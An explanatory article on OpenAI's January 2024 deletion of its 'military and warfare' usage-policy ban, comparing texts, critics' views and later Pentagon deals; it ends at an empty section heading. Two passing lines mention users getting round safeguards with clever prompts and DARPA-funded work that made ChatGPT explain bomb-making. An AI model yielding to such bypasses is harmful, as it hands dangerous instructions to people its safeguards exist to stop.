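# OpenAI's removal of its "military and warfare" ban in January 2024

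## What OpenAI's usage policy said before and after 10 January 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned using its models, including those behind ChatGPT, for "military and warfare". That day, the company published a rewritten policy without those words. The new policy still banned using the service to harm people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI presented the rewrite as a clarification and did not mention the deletion. Sam Biddle reported it two days later in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. OpenAI's later *Usage policies* (2026) permit national security uses that the company has reviewed and approved.

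### What a usage policy is

A usage policy, more generally called an acceptable use policy, lists what a company's customers may not do with its product. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 AI developers and counted 127 different restrictions, 46 of which appeared in OpenAI's. These policies have legal force because developers write them into their contracts. OpenAI's March 2023 terms of use prohibited users from violating its usage policies, and its August 2023 business terms allowed the company to use customers' inputs and outputs to enforce its policies.

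The 15 February version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) applied to "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services", including any army that opened an account. But the policy did not bind OpenAI itself, which could rewrite it at will. Klyman points out that a developer may also negotiate a separate contract with a customer its public rules would exclude, such as a weapons manufacturer. Firms that resell a model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's, have their own acceptable use policies, and it is unclear how far the developer's rules apply to their customers.

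OpenAI enforces its policy mostly after the fact. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and began monitoring use instead. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), automated classifiers flag content that might break the rules, human reviewers check that the classifiers work properly, and users who keep offending get a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. In a post about GPT-3, an earlier model, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse it. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that OpenAI banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government entities, whose holders had used ChatGPT to help plan surveillance.

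Klyman is sceptical about how well such policies work. Developers rarely disclose how they enforce them, and users can get round technical safeguards with cleverly worded prompts. Businesses are more likely than individuals to comply because they are wary of legal risk. A defence ministry would presumably behave more like a business, since its lawyers would read the ban on "military and warfare" before anyone signed a contract. If so, the ban did more to discourage official deals than to catch individual soldiers using ChatGPT for tasks such as writing memos.

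### The 2023 text

Before 10 January 2024, the core of the policy was a single list of disallowed uses. One entry banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". A separate entry further down banned "high risk government decision-making". *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a study of language models in simulated wargames, reproduces these rules in an appendix, which lists law enforcement and migration as examples under the government entry.

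OpenAI's old policy listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. This could mean that all military use counted as high-risk, so the ban covered supply spreadsheets as well as bombing plans. It could also mean that the ban covered only military activity that could get someone hurt. Biddle read it broadly, writing that the old wording would seemingly rule out any official use by the US Department of Defense. That seems the more natural reading, since a drafter who writes "including" before a list has normally decided that everything on the list counts. The narrow reading isn't absurd, though, and it would leave military work with little physical risk outside the ban.

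It is less clear when OpenAI added the military words. The changelog, a dated list of revisions at the foot of the policy page, suggests 15 February 2023. On that day OpenAI merged its separate rules on content and use cases, and gave "more specific guidance" about industries it considered high-risk. A surviving copy of that version doesn't confirm the date, because it has the headings on physical harm and government decision-making but lacks the examples that belong under them. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) lists the subjects of the November 2021 content guidelines as hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, politics, spam, deception and malware, with no mention of the military. But OpenAI kept a separate list of disallowed use cases at the time, and the ban may have begun there. The words were in place by May 2023, when The Intercept's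 *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* quoted them. So the ban lasted at least eight months and probably about eleven, if not longer.

That article was also the first public test of what the ban meant. On 8 March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an associate director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, answered a question about AI at a conference in northern Virginia. The agency analyses maps and satellite images for the US military and spy agencies. Chudoba said that "we're all looking at ChatGPT", and expected such tools, combined with the agency's own imagery analysis, to predict things a human analyst might not have thought of. He did not claim that the agency had a contract or a trial under way.

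Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, passed The Intercept's inquiry about it to a spokesperson, Alex Beck, who would not comment on Chudoba's remarks. When The Intercept asked how OpenAI would enforce the policy in this case, Beck replied only with a link to the policy.

The Intercept thought the military ban and the government ban both plainly covered what Chudoba had in mind. That seems right for the military ban, at least on the broad reading, since the agency's work includes helping the armed forces locate targets. The government ban applies less clearly, because its examples concerned police and border officials, not intelligence analysts. OpenAI had an explicit ban on its website but would not say whether it applied to a military intelligence agency.

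### The text of 10 January 2024

The new version had a different opening, in which OpenAI wrote that it wanted to give users "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit", provided they obeyed the law and did not harm themselves or anyone else. The Independent quoted this passage in *OpenAI: ChatGPT company quietly softens ban on using AI for military*. The structure also changed. Bai (2024) described three lists of prohibitions in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, a short memo for the terms-tracking project Open Terms Archive. One list applied to everyone, one to people who build on the models, and one to the GPT Store, where users share their customised versions of ChatGPT.

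The first universal rule, which WiredWhite reproduces on its website, was to comply with applicable laws. The second, the harm rule, prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others". Its examples were promoting suicide or self-harm, developing or using weapons, injuring others or destroying property, and unauthorised activities that violate the security of any service or system. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reprints the rule in full.

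OpenAI kept weapons among the prohibited uses and tightened the wording in one respect, changing the example from "weapons development" to "develop or use weapons". It removed "military and warfare", as the before-and-after screenshots in The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* confirm.

A second change is easier to overlook. The old entry covered activities with a high risk of physical harm and listed the military as a category of them, so a customer could violate the policy just by being in that line of business. The harm rule covers what a particular user does with the service. Showing a violation under the new wording requires identifying a harm or a weapon.

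OpenAI also dropped the old wording of its ban on high-risk government decision-making. The closest new rule was against "making automated decisions in domains that affect an individual's rights or well-being". It listed law enforcement and migration, which were in the old ban, as examples alongside critical infrastructure, credit, employment, housing, education and insurance. The new rule was wider than the old ban because it covered banks and landlords as well as governments, but narrower because it covered only automated decisions. It did not cover an official who asked the model for advice and then made the decision in person. The rule seems to have applied only to those building products on the models, since Bai lists another part of it, on taking unauthorised actions for users, among the rules for builders.

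The 2024 rule's open-ended list of examples did not include defence or intelligence. OpenAI (2026) has since written that its policies "have long prohibited" automating high-stakes decisions in national security without human review. That statement may be defensible because the list was open-ended, but a reader in January 2024 would have had to infer the prohibition.

### How the deletion came to light

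OpenAI announced the new policy text but left readers to notice that the military ban was missing. In its changelog entry for 10 January 2024, OpenAI said it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The Independent quoted a similar notice, with "more readable" in place of "clearer", and neither version mentions the military.

Most changelog entries are only a line or two long, and a full account of a rewrite that touched nearly every rule would have needed much more space. But OpenAI had listed much smaller changes before. An entry from February 2021 says that it had clarified "the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". Removing a ban that on its face excluded every army in the world seems at least as worth mentioning.

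The deletion was easy to miss. In a memo for a project set up to track such changes, Bai described the new universal rules as the existing restrictions, rephrased and with examples added, and did not mention military use.

Biddle noticed the change and, in an Intercept article of 12 January, compared the old and new wording and called the edit an "unannounced redaction". He also questioned the company. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, defended the new principles as easier to remember and apply, but declined to say whether the harm rule ruled out all military use. Felix did confirm that the rule barred everyone, including the military, from using the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. OpenAI was somewhat more forthcoming than it had been in Beck's reply eight months earlier, but it still would not say which military uses it allowed.

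### Five cases under both texts

The difference between the two policies is easier to see in specific jobs than in the general wording. The marks below are based on each policy's wording, with the old ban read broadly.

| Task | 2023 text | January 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising army procurement paperwork | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Finding flaws in open-source software for DARPA | Unclear | Allowed |
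| Analysing reports for a military intelligence agency | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Ranking targets for an air strike | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Designing a munition | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under the old text, the only objection to procurement paperwork was that the customer was the military. On the narrow reading, even the 2023 policy would have allowed a summary of a tender for boots, because it causes no physical harm. Biddle found signs among OpenAI's custom chatbots that US military personnel were already using the technology to speed up paperwork. The January 2024 text allowed such work because it is lawful and harms no one. It probably also allowed paperwork for buying weapons, because its harm rule mentioned developing and using weapons but not buying them. The policy now in force does mention weapons procurement.

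**Software flaws.** OpenAI was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for funding advanced research, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. The customer is military, but the work largely benefits civilians and should make physical harm less likely. An OpenAI spokesperson told the news site Verdict, in remarks that Army Technology published, that it had not been clear whether the previous policy allowed such work. The new policy removes that doubt. It bars unauthorised activities that violate a system's security, which would include using flaws in published code to break into a network without permission, but not looking for those flaws in order to fix them.

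The deletion created the most uncertainty about intelligence reports, which is roughly Chudoba's case. A digest of foreign newspapers harms nobody, but an analysis that locates a missile battery so that aircraft can hit it the next morning is much closer to the use of a weapon. Both are intelligence analysis, and an agency may not know in advance which kind a given report will be. The harm rule does not specify how many steps may lie between the model's output and an injury before OpenAI stops counting it as harm.

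The better reading of the new policy is that it still prohibited using a model to rank military targets. A ranked list of targets serves only to decide what to destroy and in which order, so the rule's words about injuring others and destroying property seem to cover it. A lawyer could argue that the pilots use the weapon and the model only sorts a list. But a text model never releases a bomb, so that reading would leave the words "use weapons" with almost nothing to apply to. Showing that the task is prohibited now takes an argument that the 2023 policy did not require.

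Both versions prohibit weapons development by name, the only case where the rewrite changed nothing. When Klyman surveyed the 30 developers' policies in spring 2024, only seven explicitly prohibited weapons-related content, and OpenAI's was still one of them.

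## OpenAI's reasons for the change and its critics' objections

OpenAI explained the change in stages between 12 and 16 January 2024, and its emphasis shifted. In the first email to The Intercept, Felix said that everyday users around the world could now build their own versions of ChatGPT and needed rules they could remember. Felix gave "Don't harm others" as an example but would not say whether it covered all military use.

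By 14 January OpenAI had given a second explanation, which Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* prints in full. An unnamed spokesperson repeated the bans on weapons, injury and destruction, and added communications surveillance. The spokesperson said there were also "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as the DARPA work, and that because it was unclear whether the old policy allowed them, OpenAI wanted "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". Felix told The Intercept much the same in a later email.

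At Davos on 16 January, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that the company had previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). She said this led many people to think the ban ruled out work that OpenAI approved of, such as the DARPA project and early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. Stars and Stripes reported that she also said OpenAI was concentrating on American security agencies for now, though the US had not asked it to limit its work with foreign militaries.

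OpenAI gave two reasons for the change: readability and a wish to work with the Pentagon. Readability explains why a long list became a few general rules, but not why "weapons" stayed as an example and "military and warfare" did not, since one is as easy to remember as the other. The wish to work with the Pentagon does explain it. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report that NBC San Diego also ran, that the company wanted both to provide clarity and to allow military uses it agreed with.

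The word "clarity" blurs the difference between OpenAI's two reasons. OpenAI could have clarified the old rule by confirming that it barred the DARPA work. Instead, it permitted the work, which changed the policy even if OpenAI was sincerely unsure whether the old rule allowed it.

There is some evidence on how much doubt there was about the ban's meaning. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years, recalls "a complete prohibition on military use" in 2021. If that is right, the ban was older than the changelog suggests. However, WIRED's reporting, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Had Banned Military Use*, describes employees who were confused in 2023 about what the policy meant. The question mentioned there is whether the policy applied to Microsoft, and deleting the military words did not answer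 it.

### Would a narrow exception have served?

OpenAI could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive cybersecurity work. The veterans project may not have needed an exception, because preventing suicide among people who have left the armed forces is not warfare.

Adding exceptions to the ban might have meant editing the policy for each new proposal, and a long list of exemptions would have been the opposite of what Felix said OpenAI wanted. But the company didn't need to publish every exemption. Under its current policy, OpenAI restricts national security uses by default and approves particular partners and uses case by case. It could have done something similar in 2024, when its main example was one project with one agency.

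A narrow exception would have covered the examples OpenAI gave, but probably not everything it wanted. OpenAI said it also wanted to be able to discuss uses it hadn't yet thought of, which a narrow exception would not have allowed.

### Safety, legality and reliability

Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI had replaced a standard of safety with one of legality. She said the old policy clearly disallowed weapons development and warfare, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Much of what armies do is lawful, so a policy that bans only unlawful uses would allow a great deal of dangerous work.

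The policy's text supports only part of this claim. The rewrite loosened the policy considerably, but legality was not the only test, because the harm rule applied on top of the duty to obey the law and banned developing weapons even for governments that may lawfully build them. Khlaaf is closer to right about other military work. Scheduling fuel convoys for an offensive is lawful, and the old ban, read naturally, forbade it, but it is unclear whether the harm rule did.

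Khlaaf also argued that even under a perfectly clear policy, using language models in war would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian casualties, because the models make things up and reproduce biases. Some Pentagon officials had similar worries. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, considered most commercial AI systems too immature to meet the department's ethical principles. Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA programme manager, had funded work that bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and got it to explain how to make a bomb.

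In a 2026 comment, Khlaaf extends the argument to systems that only advise on targets. Often a single human reviewer separates these systems from autonomous weapons, and that reviewer is likely to trust the machine too much. Khlaaf concludes that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable to advise on targets. The argument is persuasive when the reviewer has seconds to decide, but less so when an analyst has a day to check other sources.

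Khlaaf also writes that generative models are often only about 50% accurate. Accuracy varies by task, and models have improved a lot since 2024, so the objection now depends more on how models behave in situations unlike their training data, which are common in war. It is a weak objection to using a model to draft routine paperwork that somebody will check.

### Where a weapon begins

Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that removing "military and warfare" would let OpenAI support the systems used to run a war as long as it didn't help develop weapons, narrowly defined. She thought it would be disingenuous for the company to do that and claim no involvement with weapons, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control.

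Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, make a related argument about university research. They assembled 7,187 Pentagon documents inviting research proposals between 2007 and 2023, and read a selection closely. In one call for basic research on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, the Army noted that the technology could help with artillery targeting. They also describe how Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school separated weapons research from other military research. The school classed Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university had not built any weapons onto it. They argue that such distinctions give researchers "moral wiggle room". Their documents show what the Pentagon hoped to fund, but not what researchers went on to build.

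Suchman's prediction about OpenAI has proved fairly accurate. In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) named logistics, translation and summarisation among the tasks its technology could do for national security agencies.

Translation software is not a weapon in any ordinary sense, but a mistake in it can help select the wrong target. For the Associated Press investigation *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) interviewed an Israeli intelligence officer who described using Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted calls. The military can then cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but didn't attribute them to an OpenAI model. The Israeli military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations and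 that AI makes its intelligence more accurate.

The objection has two problems. The harm rule also covered injuring people and destroying property, so it probably excluded some command systems that a ban on weapons alone would have missed. The objection also has no obvious limit, since army kitchens keep soldiers in the field too. Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, told Verdict that AI could help military leaders with budgeting, strategy and non-lethal technology without harming anyone. Budgeting seems a fair example, but strategy is a much stranger one, and it shows how easily people can treat military work as harmless when they consider it apart from the weapons.

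A better test would be how directly a model's output contributes to a decision to use force. OpenAI's 2026 principles list "proximity to the use of force" as one factor to consider when reviewing targeting systems.

### Vague wording and the war in Gaza

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which researches the tech industry, called the new language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it. Felix's refusal to say which military uses counted as harm supports her complaint about vagueness. Her question about enforcement applies to the old policy too, since OpenAI wouldn't explain in 2023 how it would enforce that much plainer ban. But the rewrite made breaches harder for outsiders to prove, because they now need to know what an army uses a model for, which the army may keep secret.

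Shoker thinks AI companies keep their military policies vague to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. Her example is a Pentagon drone swarm trial that used OpenAI's open models. A company spokesperson said in February 2026 that such use had to comply with the usage policy. But Shoker points out that compliance depends on whether a voice-to-digital tool used in the steps leading to a strike counts as helping to build a weapon.

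Myers West also thought it "a notable moment" to remove the words, given the use of AI in targeting civilians in Gaza. In that comment, she didn't allege that anyone was using OpenAI's models there. A year later, Mednick and colleagues reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 had reached nearly 200 times its level before Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

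That was two months after the deletion, but the deletion probably wasn't the cause. The Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI said it had no partnership with that military, and the war is enough to explain the rise. The later reporting gives Myers West's concern more weight but doesn't show that the new policy enabled the military's use of the models.

### Did OpenAI abandon earlier commitments?

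Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) described a "slippery slope" in which the company was seeking military uses it had forbidden a year earlier. That is accurate when compared with the military ban, but it is harder to show that OpenAI broke a more fundamental promise.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use its influence for the benefit of all and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The Charter does not mention armies, war or weapons, and someone who believes that a well-armed democracy prevents wars could accept every sentence of it. The promise about power is harder to reconcile with military work, since supplying advanced AI to one country's forces may well concentrate power. But the word "unduly" leaves OpenAI to judge how much is too much.

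In Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI*, a conversation from May 2024, Altman said OpenAI was "clearly on the side of the US and our allies" but that he also wanted the technology to benefit all of humanity. He said the company constantly debated how to balance these aims and had no answer. When the moderator asked about AI that could shoot down crewed aircraft in defence of Seoul, he said he hoped that choice would never be "an OpenAI decision".

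Khlaaf pointed to a different document, a risk assessment of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). One hazard was that malicious states or political groups would use Codex to build weapons systems that kill civilians and soldiers. They judged that this would be catastrophic but was improbable because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. They therefore rated it 1E, which their framework treats as acceptable after management review. They warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced, and today's coding models are far beyond Codex's limits.

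The Intercept cited the paper by Khlaaf and colleagues as flagging the risk of military use, which is a slight overstatement. The paper is about malicious users building dangerous systems, and doesn't discuss whether OpenAI should sell to armed forces. It shows that people at OpenAI had considered the danger of weapons by 2022, but it contains no promise to stay out of military work. OpenAI also kept its rule against developing weapons.

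OpenAI set out its case on 24 October 2024, the day the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security. It argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that AI could help them protect people, deter adversaries and "even prevent future conflict". It repeated its bans on using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and said that two internal teams formally reviewed each proposed national security use. Makanju had already said at Davos that democracies "need to be in the lead on this technology".

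The argument that democracies should lead in AI is a serious one for some military work, but it supports a narrower change than the one OpenAI made. The January rewrite removed the military ban for every customer, not only for democracies. The argument also doesn't establish that OpenAI itself should supply armed forces. For that, OpenAI would need to show that democracies would be worse off without it, perhaps because they would use a less careful supplier.

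In a May 2026 letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI argued that the use of AI in conflict is "increasingly unavoidable", so the question is how to limit the harm. Even if that is true of AI in general, a company can still decide which uses to support. OpenAI also called its combination of usage rules and model safeguards "long-standing", without mentioning that those rules had once banned military use. Two months later, it more accurately described its new principles as "an evolution in our approach".

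### Changing the rule without saying so

Objections to how OpenAI changed the policy are separate from objections to military work. Even people who want OpenAI to work with the Pentagon could object to the way it made the change, and a full announcement would not have satisfied people who oppose all military work. Khlaaf and Suchman were mainly concerned with the work itself, but The Intercept also reported that the experts it consulted thought OpenAI was "silently weakening its stance".

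In its main replies, OpenAI cited its remaining ban on weapons, the absence of a military ban in its Charter, and the needs of democracies. These may be reasons to permit some military work, but they don't justify leaving the deletion of the "military and warfare" ban out of the changelog.

OpenAI may not have meant to hide the deletion. Makanju described it as part of a broader update, and whoever rewrote the page may have treated it as one edit among many. But OpenAI also had a reason to avoid attention. As CNBC noted in its report, thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with Google's AI. It's unclear from OpenAI's statements which explanation is right. The changelog for OpenAI's October 2026 policy revision did mention the new approval requirements for national security uses.

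## Military use of OpenAI's models before and after the change

Before January 2024, armed forces bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft. OpenAI got its own $200 million Pentagon contract in June 2025, seventeen months after it deleted the military ban. Removing the ban affected which deals OpenAI could make itself much more than whether armed forces could use its models.

### Military work while the ban stood

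On 9 August 2023, five months before OpenAI rewrote its policy, DARPA (2023) announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and fix software flaws automatically. OpenAI later gave this project as a reason for the rewrite. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to make their technology and expertise available to the competing teams. Although the models' users would be contestants rather than soldiers, OpenAI had publicly agreed to help a Pentagon agency while its policy banned "military and warfare".

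In June 2023, Microsoft began offering US government agencies OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI cloud service. Bloomberg reported that one early user would be the Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon office that collects and shares military research. An official at the center confirmed that it would experiment with the models.

In March 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year but did not say exactly when the Pentagon got access. The official's on-the-record statement from 2023 makes WIRED's report easier to believe, though it describes only a plan and concerns a research office rather than combat.

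There is better evidence about the Israeli army. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* draws on records from Israel's defence ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. They show that the army began buying GPT-4 through Azure in August 2023. In October, when the war in Gaza began, its monthly use of Azure's AI services was seven times the September level, and by March 2024 it was 64 times that level. (Mednick and colleagues' figure of nearly 200 times for the same month uses a different starting point.) In the first year of the war, GPT-4 made up about a quarter of this use and translation about half.

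The first surge came while OpenAI still banned military use. The records don't show what the army did with GPT-4. About a third of the purchases were for systems cut off from the internet, which suggests intelligence or combat work more than office work. However, the reporters could not establish whether GPT-4 ran on those systems.

Microsoft also suggested uses much closer to combat. At a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles in October 2023, it proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help train battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a battle and coordinate artillery, air strikes and troop movements. Apparently, DALL-E would generate artificial pictures, such as aerial views of tank columns, from which the software could learn to recognise real ones. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) revealed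 the presentation, which the journalist Jack Poulson dates to 17 October in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*.

This was a sales pitch, and there is no evidence that anyone acted on it. Microsoft's slide listed the idea among "common" government uses, but the company told The Intercept that the work had not begun. Liz Bourgeous, an OpenAI spokesperson, said OpenAI had no part in Microsoft's presentation and had not discussed such uses with US defence agencies. But at the same event, nearly three months before it dropped the ban, OpenAI gave its own presentation on what it could offer the Pentagon.

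### How the ban missed Microsoft's customers

Azure OpenAI customers contract with Microsoft and run the models in its cloud. Microsoft told The Intercept in April 2024 that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used any OpenAI tool under such a contract, and it said the same of Azure OpenAI in its 2026 reply to WIRED. Microsoft had no general objection to military customers and had sold to them for years.

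OpenAI has mostly acted as if only Microsoft's terms apply to militaries that buy its models through Microsoft. It told +972 Magazine that it had no partnership with the Israeli military, and did not answer questions about what it knew of that military's use of its products. Yet its 2023 policy, as written, applied to "all users of OpenAI's models". When Mednick and colleagues asked about Israel, OpenAI also cited its own rules against weapons and harm, which would be irrelevant if only Microsoft's terms applied. Someone who read the ban on OpenAI's website in 2023 would have had little reason to suspect that an army could buy GPT-4 from Microsoft.

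Microsoft has therefore been the one to judge whether a military customer broke the rules. Microsoft (2025) reported that a first review had found no Israeli military use that violated its terms of service. After The Guardian published more precise allegations, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

Sales through Microsoft continued after January 2024, with customers more directly involved in combat. On 30 September 2024, US Africa Command, which runs American military operations across most of the continent, set out its case for buying Azure services without considering other suppliers. The Intercept obtained the document and reported in *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) that the command listed "OpenAI tools" among the features it considered essential. The whole purchase was worth less than $15 million, and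 the document gives little detail about how the command would use the models beyond analysing large amounts of data. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft.

Microsoft also put the models on secret networks well before OpenAI did. In May 2024, as DefenseScoop reported, it placed GPT-4 in a top-secret cloud, cut off from outside networks, for the Pentagon to use. Approval for actual top-secret work seems to have come later, since Microsoft told WIRED that it dated from 2025. That April, Microsoft (2025) announced that Azure OpenAI was authorised for every level of US government classification.

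Removing the ban probably had little effect on military use of OpenAI's models. An army that bought from Microsoft did not need OpenAI's permission before January 2024, and Microsoft's terms still governed the sale afterwards. The new policy may have made some buyers more comfortable, but it does not appear in any of the purchase records.

### OpenAI looks for defence customers

OpenAI's defence business grew slowly at first. In April 2024, three months after the rewrite, Bourgeous said the company had not sold any tools to the Department of Defense. OpenAI then began to build a sales operation. In June it appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. It also put Katrina Mulligan, who had worked at the Pentagon, in charge of national security partnerships, and partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps government agencies buy from private companies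 quickly. Fortune reported that the Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI in October. None named OpenAI, though its models may have reached the Pentagon through other contractors. In late November, Fortune (2024) wrote that most of the military's work with generative AI still seemed to consist of small projects and tests.

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other military systems. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) describes a plan to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats, so that the combined system could "detect, assess and respond" to potentially lethal aircraft in real time. The joint statement, published in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), lists crewed aircraft among the dangers to allied forces but describes the partnership's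 focus as defence against unmanned aircraft.

This was a much bigger step than finding software flaws for DARPA. The purpose is defensive, and stopping an armed drone may save the people underneath it. But "respond" may well mean shooting the drone down, and OpenAI's harm rule prohibited using weapons and destroying property. The work could still comply with the rule if the model only spots and classifies the drone while a person or another system fires, or if OpenAI read the rule as not covering self-defence. Some OpenAI employees were worried, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* (2024). The announcement described what the companies hoped to build and is not evidence that any system went into service.

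### The $200 million contract

On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million prototype contract with OpenAI. That figure was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at the start (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to the procurement database HigherGov, the end date later moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and the potential value rose by one dollar to $1,999,999. The HigherGov entry dates from 31 March 2026, so it may miss later spending.

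The Pentagon's notice said that OpenAI would build prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" roughly means office work. Washington Technology's *OpenAI awarded $200M DOD prototype contract* (2025) listed mostly enterprise uses: administration, health care for soldiers and their families, cyber operations, and the management of programme and purchasing data.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The pages cover OpenAI's Pentagon contract and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics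 to intelligence and warfighting. All four contracts also state the hope that the work would help refine the companies' models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

The companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon. They would comment on its AI strategy, brief officials on what future models might do, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own products. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Khlaaf told The Intercept that letting companies assess the dangers of their own products was a conflict of interest, and that independent assessors would serve the public better. The objection is fair if the Pentagon relies only on the companies' forecasts, but if it also runs its own tests, it makes sense to ask the developers what they know.

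Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and war at the University of Cambridge, read the contracts as evidence that engineers are working closely with the military on "AI systems for surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contracts support her point that they are working closely together, but are weaker evidence about targeting, because the language made public names broad fields rather than particular products. The Pentagon later added items to the list of what it was buying, but the government redacted their descriptions, so outsiders can't tell whether they include a targeting tool.

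OpenAI probably had to delete the ban before it could accept a contract like this. It could in theory have kept the ban and negotiated a private exception, but a contract for "warfighting" prototypes would have been hard to defend while its website forbade "military and warfare". The order of events doesn't establish that OpenAI dropped the words to win such a contract, although the company said in January 2024 that it wanted to be able to discuss national security work. The deletion also doesn't explain the contract's timing. The Pentagon made deals of the same size with four AI developers that summer, and one of them, Google, had dropped its own pledge against weapons and surveillance work only that February. This suggests that the Pentagon's demand for advanced models determined when the contracts came, and that OpenAI's new policy allowed it to accept one.

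### ChatGPT for office work

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, which had opened two months earlier with Google's Gemini. Staff could use it, for example, to summarise policy documents, draft procurement papers and write compliance checklists, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). The tool was not yet available, though some coverage treated it as if it were. Developers spent months building a version for sensitive but unclassified information and testing its security, and ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

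Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the next day, in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, that the platform already had 1.7 million users among the department's roughly three million staff. Those people had been using Gemini, so the figure counts potential rather than actual ChatGPT users. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much computing power and too good a connection to be suitable for combat.

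The deletion changed this deal more plainly than any of OpenAI's other military deals, because the old and new policies differed most clearly on routine paperwork.

### The break with Anthropic and the classified-network agreement

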